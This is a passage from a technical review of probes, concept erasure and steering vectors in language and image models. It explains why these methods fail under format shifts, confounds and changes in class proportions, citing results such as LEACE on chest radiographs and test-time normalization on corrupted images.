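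*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds a similar pattern across kinds of dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five basic kinds of truth transferred to the other four. A probe trained on sycophancy did not transfer to these five kinds. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying usually scored false examples of these kinds above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, moved the representation of sycophancy farther from those of the other kinds. A direction that worked before a model update can therefore stop working afterward, even on the same prompts.

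Retraining the readout does not necessarily help either. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the concept is whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers then improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages. The reversed answers agreed with a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the original model. This suggests that the fine-tuning had tied the answer to a direction that is valid for news but misleading for chat.

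*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports a case similar to the earlier example of short requests and long transcripts. Probes trained on single statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Ending every prompt with the same phrase, which asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation, improved transfer significantly. This remedy needs no labels for the new format. It makes the activations more alike by changing the prompts, so it can be used only where the builder controls the prompt and the extra text does no harm.

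### When the concept is associated with the task

The vector between two class means can also include a difference unrelated to the concept. If most true statements in the fitting data were affirmative and most false ones negated, the vector from false to true would include part of the shift caused by negation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for erasure and proves that two reasonable goals conflict.

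Their main example is a hospital that shares embeddings, the vectors a model computes from images, so that others can detect pneumothorax (air around the lung). The hospital wants to hide whether a patient already has a chest tube, which treats that condition. Global guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict whether a patient has a tube across all patients, while task-conditional guardedness means that none can predict this among patients with the same diagnosis.

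Let π be the share of patients with pneumothorax. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares with a tube among patients with and without it, μ₁ and μ₀ the two groups' mean embeddings, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between embedding and tube status within each group. The covariance between embedding and tube status over all patients is then

π c₁ + (1 − π) c₀ + π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

LEACE makes this sum zero. If tubes are more common among patients with pneumothorax and the mean embeddings still differ between diagnoses, the last term is not zero. At least one of c₁ and c₀ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear classifier can detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Global and task-conditional guardedness can both hold only if the edit also removes the difference in means that a linear readout uses for the diagnosis.

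In the hospital's data, about 88 percent of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without one. A linear score that averages 1 with pneumothorax and 0 without it, regardless of tubes, therefore averages 0.88 over patients with a tube and 0.11 over the others. Global guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the edit keeps the gap between diagnoses at 1, it must lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.77 relative to others with the same diagnosis, which makes treated patients look healthier than they are.

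The same conflict probably contributed to the gap that remained within professions in the biographies that Singh and colleagues studied, since gender is associated with profession and a linear classifier could still predict profession after the edit.

### Measurements on faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photos from four image models. In each of 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA dataset, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. On the fitting data, linear probes for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new photos, they trained classifiers that also received the task label, and compared only photos with the same label. This conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model.

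Most of that leakage has little to do with the conflict between the two goals. The classifiers included small neural networks, and LEACE has no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers. Networks without the task label did about as well when tested on all photos together, scoring 0.863 to 0.903. A linear classifier given the task label measures the conflict better. For the image model CLIP, it scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest association.

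Task and concept are much more strongly associated in the chest radiographs, which are 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. The table also includes task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the remedy He and colleagues propose. All values are AUROCs on new patients, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs.

| What the classifier predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
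|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, better of linear and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made pneumothorax much harder to detect linearly and still left tubes detectable. As the calculation above predicts, pneumothorax cases with a tube became harder to detect than those without one. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss in pneumothorax detection and left tubes about as detectable as LEACE did.

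TC-LEACE removes both within-group covariances, c₁ and c₀, instead of the overall covariance, and preserves the difference between diagnoses. It is still a single affine map that makes the smallest possible edit under its constraints. Fitting it requires images labeled for both diagnosis and tube, but applying it requires no labels. By design, someone who can infer the diagnosis from the edited embedding can still guess the tube from it.

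In the table, TC-LEACE does not look better than LEACE at hiding tubes from a linear classifier, although this is what its guarantee covers. This is probably because there were too few examples. Tubes without pneumothorax are rare, and He and colleagues had only about 100 such images to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from. When they fitted and tested both edits on the same embeddings, the linear classifier scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

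On the celebrity photos, where most associations are weak, TC-LEACE's advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It removed about two thirds of the cross-group part of LEACE's damage in the third of pairs with the strongest association, but was slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. None of these experiments used a language model, but the algebra applies to any vectors, including activations.

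### Fitting within strata

A similar correction for steering vectors is to compute the difference in means within each stratum, such as affirmative and negated sentences, and then average the results. In Bürger and colleagues' model, the two vectors are 2(t_G + t_P) and 2(t_G − t_P), so their average is 2t_G. Averaging removes t_P, which reverses under negation, and also any difference between strata that an uneven mix of true and false statements would otherwise introduce.

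But the average is a compromise. The table shows how far each choice lands from the mean of the true statements when it starts from the false ones.

| Steering vector | Labels for fitting | Needed for each new prompt | Miss on affirmative | Miss on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on affirmative sentences | Truth | Nothing | 0 | 4t_P |
| Average over both strata | Truth and negation | Nothing | −2t_P | 2t_P |
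| One vector per stratum | Truth and negation | Whether it is negated | 0 | 0 |

Separate vectors are best if a simple rule can identify the stratum. A language or a chat template is easy to identify this way, but a topic or the user's intention is harder. The rule's errors can be serious. In this example, a prompt that receives the wrong vector misses by 4t_P in one direction or the other.

A probe may need only the average direction. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier that uses t_G and a direction for negation. It was 94 percent accurate on unseen topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated sentences. In role-playing scenarios where Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes lied, it classified 95 percent of replies correctly, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression, though the test had only 104 clear-cut replies. On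 statements joined by "and" or "or", it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 70 percent for logistic regression, so a direction that works in two strata is not necessarily reliable in a third.

Fitting on more kinds of data helps when they share a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a single probe trained on all of its datasets did well on each one, including those where narrower probes failed. Training such a probe requires truth labels from every kind of prompt. Steering would similarly require examples of both the starting and the desired behavior in every stratum.

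Braun's thesis offers a partial check that needs no stratum labels, which is to compute the difference in activations for each pair of contrasting examples and measure how well these differences agree in direction. Higher agreement predicted more reliable steering across the 36 behaviors. Low agreement may mean that the fitting data mix several strata whose differences point in different directions. High agreement doesn't rule out failure on new prompts, since the differences could agree perfectly on affirmative sentences and still reverse on negated ones.

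### Letting the activation choose its vector

Input-dependent steering replaces known strata with clusters that an algorithm finds in the activations. The clustered and kernelized methods described in the previous section already work this way. A newer method, IDEEA, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, needs labels only for the concept. It works inside attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens:

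1. In each selected head, divide the activations with the desired behavior into between two and six clusters, and those without it into the same number.
2. Pair each undesired cluster with a desired one so that the resulting arrows agree in direction as much as possible.
3. For a new activation, add the arrow that belongs to the nearest cluster, or alternatively the arrow most closely aligned with the activation.

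The second step assumes that the concept has roughly the same direction everywhere, which is doubtful for cases like negation. Suppose the four clusters are exactly the true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements, and that m, t_G and t_P are perpendicular to each other. The correct pairing then gives the more similar arrows only if m is more than twice as long as t_P. Otherwise, IDEEA would pair false affirmative statements with true negated ones, and its arrows would add or remove a negation as well as change the truth value.

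Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score was the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the version of IDEEA that picks the most closely aligned direction raised this score by 34 percent relative to the unsteered model. The best competing method, which applies the same pair of projections to every input, raised it by 17 percent, and a single difference-in-means vector per head raised it by 16 percent.

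Much of IDEEA's lead comes from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. Over the other five models, the average gain was about 20 percent for IDEEA, 21 percent for the projections and 6 percent for the single vector. The comparison between IDEEA and the single vector is the most relevant to input dependence, since both methods add difference vectors to selected heads. When Wang and colleagues dropped the pairing step, so that each activation could be matched with any two clusters, the score was lower on all six models than with the nearest-cluster version.

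In one test, Wang and colleagues fitted the vectors on safe and unsafe responses from one dataset, then measured how often Llama-3-8B responded safely to malicious prompts from another. It did so 74 percent of the time without steering, 79 percent with a single vector per head and 85 percent with the nearest-cluster version of IDEEA. The version that had done best on TruthfulQA reached only 79 percent. They chose the strength, heads and number of clusters using some of the new prompts, so the test does not show how well the vectors transfer to prompts from a completely unfamiliar source.

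A fixed direction produced the most safe responses on this test, at 92 percent. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many simpler features. The same method turned left-leaning political statements into right-leaning ones in only 0.2 percent of cases, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the two versions of IDEEA.

Clusters can represent only the kinds of prompt that were in the fitting data. If the prompts in deployment are a new mix of familiar kinds, choosing among several vectors can correct for the change without new labels. If they are in a new language or format, IDEEA has the same weakness as the kernelized method, because its selection rule does not weaken the edit far from the fitting examples.

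## When the mix of prompts changes

Domain maps can also fail when the activations within each class stay the same, because a change in the class proportions alone can move the pooled mean.

### Two classes and a threshold

Suppose a readout uses a single coordinate. Answered requests are normally distributed around 0 and refused requests around 4, both with variance 1, and the readout predicts a refusal above 2. It is wrong on 2.3 percent of each class. Half of the fitting prompts are refused requests, but only 10 percent of the deployment prompts are. The readout's error in deployment is still 2.3 percent because neither class has moved, so the activations need no correction.

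But the pooled mean has fallen from 2 to 0.4. A domain map that matches the means adds 1.6 to every deployment activation, which centers the answered requests at 1.6 and the refused requests at 5.6. About 34 percent of the answered requests now lie above the threshold, and the overall error is 31 percent. Matching the variance as well stretches the deployment activations around their mean by a factor of 1.43. Because that mean is now exactly at the threshold, stretching moves no activation across it and the error stays at 31 percent.

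Matching the two distributions perfectly would cause even more errors. Half of the fitting activations lie above the threshold, so half of the deployment activations would too, although only 10 percent of them come from refused requests. At least 40 percent of the predictions would then be wrong. The table gives the error for several deployment mixes. The last column assumes a map that preserves the order of the activations.

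| Refused requests in deployment | No domain map | Means matched, with or without variances | Whole distribution matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 31.0% | 40.0% |

With more coordinates, the unwanted correction points in a particularly bad direction. If the share of refused requests changes from p to q, and the class means are μ₀ for answered and μ₁ for refused requests, the pooled mean changes by

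(q − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is a multiple of the difference-in-means steering vector, so a domain map that cancels it steers every prompt, in this example by 0.4 of the vector that turns answers into refusals. Gemma's error rates differed by up to 65 points between the medical collections of Jafar and colleagues, so the unwanted steering there could reach 0.65 of the vector between correct and incorrect answers.

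The domain map is still worthwhile if something else has also shifted the activations far enough. Suppose a new chat template moves both classes up by u. The activations are off by u without a domain map and by 1.6 with mean matching, whatever u is, so the map helps only when u is larger than 1.6. If the template moves both classes down, mean matching never helps in this example, because without it the readout can at worst miss every refusal, which is an error of 10 percent.

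### A lower bound on the error

Zhao and colleagues prove that some damage is unavoidable whenever a method aligns the activations of two domains that have different class proportions. Let d_Y be the distance between the label proportions of the two domains and d_Z the distance between their activation distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

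Each distance is the square root of a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their equal mixture. Zhao and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, which implies that they used base-2 logarithms.

The proof uses the fact that a readout computes its predictions from the activations, so the distribution of predictions cannot differ between the two domains more than the distribution of activations does. A readout with few errors must also predict each class about as often as the class occurs. If the activations have the same distribution in both domains but the classes do not, the predictions cannot match the class frequencies in both, so the readout must make errors in at least one domain.

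For a change from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence between the label proportions is 0.147. Under perfect alignment d_Z is zero, so the two errors must sum to at least 0.073 (0.051 with natural logarithms). The true minimum is far higher. With perfect alignment, the readout predicts refusals at the same rate r in both domains, so its error is at least |r − 0.5| on the fitting prompts and at least |r − 0.1| in deployment, and these sum to at least 0.4. In the example, matching means gives a smaller sum, 0.33, because it aligns the distributions imperfectly.

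The formula also covers partial alignment. Zhao and colleagues extend it to methods that transform the two domains differently, such as a domain map that edits only deployment activations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to more than two classes and to cases like this one, where the classes overlap and the input does not determine the label.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks trained to recognize digits. They used the adversarial method DANN to align pairs of datasets in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so the change in frequencies may not explain all of the decline.

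### Aligning classes instead of pools

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a different goal, generalized label shift, in which the distribution of activations within each class is the same in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs, which is rarely realistic. For example, handwritten digits from two sources may look quite different as images but have similar contours. Likewise, refused requests in English and Portuguese are different texts, but a middle layer might represent them the same way, or a good domain map might make their activations match.

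If the condition holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest per-class error rate on the source. In the example, both classes have an error rate of 2.3 percent, so the bound is 4.6 percent, which equals the readout's summed error without a domain map. Low source error is essential because a map that sends every activation to the same point also satisfies generalized label shift.

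One might hope to match the classes and the pools together. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that this is impossible when the proportions differ. For two classes the proof takes one line. Let f₀ and f₁ be the densities of the answered and refused activations, the same in both domains. The pooled densities then differ by

(q − p)(f₁ − f₀).

If q and p differ, this is zero only when f₁ = f₀, in which case the activations carry no information about the concept. With more classes, the proof assumes that no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others. So if the mix has changed and the pooled activations still match perfectly, the classes must be misaligned.

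Luo and Ren also prove that no transformation of the activations can correct the change completely, since moving activations does not alter how many belong to each class. Aligning the classes and weighting the fitting data to match the deployment proportions does work, because the error of any readout on the weighted data then equals its error in deployment. In the example, the best threshold is 2 when the classes are equally common and 2.55 on the weighted data. Using 2.55 instead of 2 lowers the deployment error from 2.3 to 1.2 percent.

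The same weights correct the domain map. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source example by its class's share of the target data divided by that class's share of the source data. Here the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for answered requests and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for refused ones. The weighted fitting mean is 0.4, equal to the deployment mean, so the domain map correctly leaves the activations unchanged. If a template also moves both classes up by 3, the deployment mean becomes 3.4 and the weighted map subtracts exactly 3, while the unweighted map would subtract only 1.4.

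Matching the weighted distribution does not guarantee that the classes match, because a map could swap parts of them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the classes occupy separate regions and each class stays in its own region in both domains. Unlabeled prompts are not enough to confirm the second condition.

### Networks that recompute their own statistics

The clearest experimental evidence comes from image classifiers with batch normalization layers. These layers subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation, normally using averages stored during training. Test-time batch normalization instead recomputes both from the current batch of unlabeled test images. This is a domain map that matches the mean and variance of each channel separately, at many layers.

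Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* that recomputing the statistics gave an error of 20 percent when each batch contained an even mix of classes and 79 percent when a few classes dominated each batch. The table gives the error on three standard sets of corrupted photos, again with uneven batches. For ImageNet-C, the researchers sorted the images by class.

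| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Alignment to a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 43.5% | 75.7% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR100-C | 46.5% | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 95.8% | 64.8% |

The last column shows results for the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. Before deployment, they record the average statistics of the source features. During deployment, they blend the stored normalization statistics with those of the first batch, then gradually adjust the layers' scales and offsets to bring the test features closer to the recorded averages. The adjustments conflict less because every batch is compared with the same averages. A second loss rewards confident predictions. Without it, the errors were 28.1, 35.8 and 70.1 percent.

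These results do not show that the remedy can handle a lasting change in the mix. The classes were unevenly ordered, but they were probably about equally common over each whole stream, so slow adjustment could average out the imbalance. If 90 percent of all the images belonged to one class, pulling their average toward a balanced reference could reproduce the error in the two-class example.

*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the mix by using uncorrupted images of the kind a CIFAR-10 classifier had learned to recognize. The classifier was 95.0 percent accurate with its stored statistics, but only 19.9 percent accurate with statistics recomputed from batches of a single class.

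Accuracy drops most for the most common class, as in the threshold example. In a batch of cat photos, the batch mean is roughly the mean for cats, and subtracting it removes much of what identifies a cat. Vianna and colleagues point out that other classes are barely affected if their means lie in nearly orthogonal directions. The failure is then easy to miss in a test that weights every class equally.

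Their remedy, Hybrid-TTN, recomputes the statistics only in channels that are not very sensitive to the class:

1. Before deployment, run images of each class through the network and measure how far each channel's mean and standard deviation move from their stored values.
2. In each layer, keep the stored statistics for the most class-sensitive channels. The share of such channels rises from 0 percent in the first normalization layer to 100 percent in the last.
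3. Use the resulting predictions to estimate the class mix, choose the channels again with more weight on the common classes, and make the final predictions.

On single-class batches of uncorrupted images, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 75.1 to 8.0 points. Under the heaviest corruption, accuracy was 59.2 percent with stored statistics, 17.0 percent with recomputed statistics and 63.0 percent with Hybrid-TTN.

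Most of the improvement came from the rule about depth. When Vianna and colleagues chose the channels at random but kept that rule, the loss on uncorrupted images was 21.9 points. Classes overlap more in the early layers, so the mix of classes has less effect on the pooled statistics there. A domain map for a language model may likewise be safer at a layer where the concept is not yet well separated, although these experiments did not test that.

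Moderate changes in the mix may do little harm. Vianna and colleagues trained a classifier on liver ultrasound images, 84 percent of which showed fatty liver, and tested it on images from another institution where the share was 69 percent. Most adaptation methods, including plain recomputation, maintained or improved accuracy.

Both papers are from 2024 and use older image networks. Current language models normalize each token separately, without batch statistics, so they don't have this weakness built in. But refitting a domain map on each day's or each user's prompts can recreate it. One user may send fifty similar requests in a row, much like the uneven batches in these tests.

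### How the mix affects steering vectors

Label shift alone does not affect a difference-in-means vector, because adding more prompts of the same kind to a class only gives a more precise estimate of the same class mean. LEACE's guarantee also still holds, since it depends only on the class means. MidSteer is affected because its formula includes the ratio of the two concepts in the fitting data.

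A rule that selects which activations to edit is more sensitive to label shift. Suppose the classes at 0 and 4 are non-toxic and toxic text, and the intervention edits every activation above 2. When the classes are equally common, 2.3 percent of the edited activations come from non-toxic text. If only 1 percent of deployment text is toxic, that share rises to about 70 percent, even though the rule's accuracy on each class has not changed.

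The bigger danger for steering vectors is the one described earlier for negation, that the two classes of the fitting data contain different mixes of topics, languages or styles. Suppose topic k adds a vector τ_k to every activation, and its share is a_k among the examples of the desired behavior and b_k among the rest. If δ is the true difference due to the concept, the difference in means is

δ + Σ_k (a_k − b_k) τ_k.

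If 90 percent of the desired examples are about cooking and 20 percent of the others are, the vector includes 0.7 times the difference between the mean activations for cooking and for the remaining topics. Adding the vector to an activation makes the model more likely to write about cooking, whatever the user asked about.

This is a confound in the fitting mix, not a shift between fitting and deployment. The formula does not include the deployment mix, so the vector is wrong even if users ask about the same topics as the builder's prompts. A probe can fail to reveal the problem because topic helps it tell the two classes apart on the fitting data, and it fails only when topic no longer predicts class.

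Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench and clustered the instructions into five topic groups by their activations. They then built two fitting sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent drawn from a single group.

They computed a steering vector from each set by subtracting the average of all the class means from the target concept's mean. The vector scored 0.565 on AxBench with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix. The skewed-mix vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic made up about 72 percent of its squared length. Removing that component, which requires knowing the topics, raised the score to 0.583, so the topic explains essentially all of the loss.

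Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering, a method for removing confounds without topic labels. For each concept, they compute a scatter matrix, the average of x xᵀ over the concept's examples, where x is an activation minus the average of all the class means. They subtract r times the average matrix of the other concepts from the target's matrix, then keep only the part of the steering vector along the top k eigenvectors of the result. This favors directions in which the target's examples spread out and the other concepts' do not. On the skewed set, the filtered vector scored 0.543, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.071.

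The filter can treat a topic as a nuisance only if the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. If all the target's examples are about cooking and none of the others are, cooking meets the criterion just as well as the concept does, so the filter will keep it.

On AxBench's ordinary data, which had no planted topic, the same filter raised the score of plain difference-in-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 on three models, so ordinary fitting sets probably contain confounds too. Some of the benefit may come from tuning, since Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept. Using one setting for all concepts lowered the AxBench score of their complete method by 0.14 to 0.19.

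The model's own answer can also be a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a model that labels sentence pairs as entailment or contradiction. When the two sentences contradict each other, success almost always means the model answered "contradiction", and failure means it answered "entailment". A vector between successes and failures therefore captures a preference for one label, and adding it can override the answer without improving the reasoning. Using the first principal component instead of the difference in means did not help, and accuracy on entailment pairs dropped to 44.2 percent.

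### Balancing the fitting prompts

The direct way to remove a confound is to give both concept classes the same mix of topics, so that a_k = b_k and the unwanted sum vanishes. This requires topic labels, or pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write such pairs for steering image generators. It warns that a biased set of pairs can still link attributes. If most of the old people in the examples are men, for example, the vector for age will also change gender.

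Balancing works only if each topic includes examples of both classes, which makes the sentence-pair task difficult. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes balancing successes and failures by class, but if nearly all the failures are contradiction pairs, there are few failed entailment pairs to balance them with. It also suggests removing the part of the vector that directly favors particular output words, and adding examples with the labels swapped.

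If the concept's direction varies between topics, a balanced vector is only an average, and the builder has to choose the weights. In the earlier model of true and false statements, equal weights missed by 2t_P in size on both affirmative and negated sentences. If 90 percent of deployment sentences are affirmative, weights that match this mix give 2t_G + 1.6t_P, which misses by only 0.4t_P on affirmative sentences but by 3.6t_P on negated ones. This reduces the average squared miss by almost two thirds but increases the miss on the rarer negated sentences. If those are safety-critical, equal weights or separate vectors are the better choice.

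### Reweighting

A builder who cannot collect new prompts can weight each existing prompt by the desired share of its stratum divided by that stratum's current share. This is valid if the deployment prompts within each stratum resemble the fitting prompts there. When weighting topics for a steering vector, the builder must apply the weights within each concept class, or the two classes will still have different topic mixes. When correcting a domain map for a change in class proportions, the builder uses the concept classes as the strata, and each class must match across domains apart from changes the map can undo.

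Reweighting makes the estimates less precise. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are about cooking and 10 are about medicine, and the builder wants the two topics to count equally. Each cooking prompt gets a weight of 0.56 and each medical prompt a weight of 5, so ten prompts make up half of the average. If the prompts vary equally within the two topics, the weighted mean is only as precise as a mean of 36 equally weighted prompts. If there are no medical prompts, reweighting can't make up for their absence. The problem is worse for covariances, because there are often too few prompts to estimate them even before reweighting.

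### Estimating the deployment proportions

If the classes have not moved, a builder can estimate their proportions from unlabeled prompts by correcting the readout's predictions for its known errors. In the example, the readout correctly flags 97.7 percent of refused requests and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of answered ones. In deployment it flags 11.8 percent of all requests. The estimated share of refused requests is then

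(0.118 − 0.023) / (0.977 − 0.023) ≈ 0.10,

which is correct. With more classes, the same calculation uses the inverse of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the readout predicts each class for each true class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that this gives the correct weights if generalized label shift holds and the matrix is invertible. Inversion amplifies sampling noise, so in practice they fit the weights by least squares and require them to be nonnegative and to imply shares that sum to one.

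The estimate can be badly wrong if the classes have moved. Suppose a new template also shifts both classes up by 1. The readout now flags 24 percent of requests, and the formula gives a share of 23 percent instead of 10 percent. Estimating the share after matching the pooled means is worse. The readout then flags 41 percent of requests, so the mix wrongly appears to have hardly changed. If the pooled match were perfect, the estimate would be 50 percent for any deployment mix.

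Estimates that update continuously have the same weakness. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep a running average of an image classifier's predictions, starting with equal shares for all classes. A small additional network uses this average to adjust the classifier's last layer. The method can follow a changing mix, but the average does not correct for the classifier's errors. Park and colleagues observe that a model trained on unbalanced data tends to favor the classes that were common in training.

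If both classes have moved by the same amount, the pooled variance can help narrow down q, the share of refused requests. In the example, this variance is 1 + 16q(1 − q), which a shared shift does not change. A variance of 2.44 means that q is 0.1 or 0.9, and the direction of the longer tail shows which. But this depends on the variance within each class staying at 1, and a new format could easily change that too.

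Labeling some deployment prompts is usually more reliable. With a random sample of 200 prompts, the standard error for a share of 10 percent is about 2 percentage points. In the example, an error of that size in the weights would put the domain map off by about 0.08, while the unweighted map is off by 1.6.

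## Why matched activations can still give different behavior

The failures described so far came from differences between fitting and deployment prompts. An intervention can also fail on the fitting prompts themselves, even when every moment matches, because the output depends on how later layers respond to the edit.

Someone who says an intervention works may mean that the edited activations have the desired statistics, that the output changes, or that later layers use the edited value as they would a natural one. Matching the statistics does not guarantee that the output changes, because later layers may not use the edited activation or may draw on other tokens instead. A change in output also does not show how later layers use the edited value.

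Suppose a model is adding up a bill. The total so far is 40, the next item costs 5, and an edit makes the model write 50 instead of 45. The edit may have changed the model's running total from 40 to 45, or it may just have made "50" more likely. To tell which, we can change the next item's price to 8 and apply the same edit. The model will write 53 if the edit changed the running total, and 50 if it only made "50" more likely.

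### An edit that later layers use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state combines one of four regions with one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the order. The task had two versions, with rules taken from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

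The edit reverses the phase inside the model but leaves the written text alone:

1. On separate examples, compute the mean activation for each of the eight states at layer 12, at the token where the model writes the phase.
2. In a new sequence, take the mean for the state with the same region and the opposite phase, and subtract the mean for the current state.
3. Keep only the part of this difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace associated with the phase, and add it to the activation.
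4. Check which phase the model predicts after the next move.

The edit uses a difference-in-means vector like those in earlier sections, restricted to 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. Shih and colleagues scored only the cases where the original and edited states lead to different next phases. The model followed the edited state in 80 percent of these cases under the Q8 rules and 91 percent under the D8 rules, compared with about 2 percent when the edit used random directions.

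The prediction also changed correctly when they changed the next move, as in the bill example. In another control, they inserted an activation from a real sequence that had continued with the wrong phase for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases for Q8 and 90 percent for D8. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, at 93 and 94 percent.

The effect depended on training the model to write the intermediate states. In both the original Qwen model and one fine-tuned to give only final answers, a linear probe can read the phase at this token with perfect accuracy, because the phase is the token itself. But after the same edit, both models predicted the next phase no better than chance. Later layers did not use the phase information in the activation to update the state.

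In these tests, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model wrote its own states, they kept only the sequences that were correct up to the edit, which were 46 percent for Q8 and 77 percent for D8. In those sequences, the final answer agreed with the edited state in 72 percent of cases for Q8 and 85 percent for D8.

They also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, which averages the outputs of a few attention heads that promote the desired answer. This produced the target phase in 64 percent of held-out cases, compared with 80 percent for the other edit. But the function vector was about twice as long as the other edit, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Very different edits can therefore have similar success rates, although later layers might convert one into the other.

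### Transplanting a natural activation

Ordinary language tasks rarely have a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test. If steering works by recreating the activation the model naturally has when it performs the task, then inserting that activation directly should also work, and a steering vector should work at about the size of the natural change.

The experiments had Qwen2.5-7B convert verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words, which hid the task. The interventions edited activations at the last token of the shuffled prompts to try to restore the correct answer.

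On 64 new prompts per model, Shih and colleagues measured how much an intervention raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. They divided the average gain by the average gain from a reference intervention, which copied in the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. In the table, 0 means no gain and 1 means the same gain as the reference.

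| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Difference in means, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
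| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Transplanting the natural activation at one layer had less than 2 percent of the reference effect. The transplant matches natural activations better than any moment-matching map could, because every edited activation equals its natural counterpart and so all moments agree. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. MidSteer showed a milder version of this pattern, reducing toxicity in Llama-2 at strength 5 but not at strength 1.

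A vector's size alone does not explain the effect. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped, and the difference in means did almost nothing even at 26 times its natural size. In Qwen, several vectors worked about equally well, including one for a different task.

Two further tests gave no sign that steering creates a lasting task state. When Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it some layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network. When they swapped the labels for the correct and incorrect answers, the unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not.

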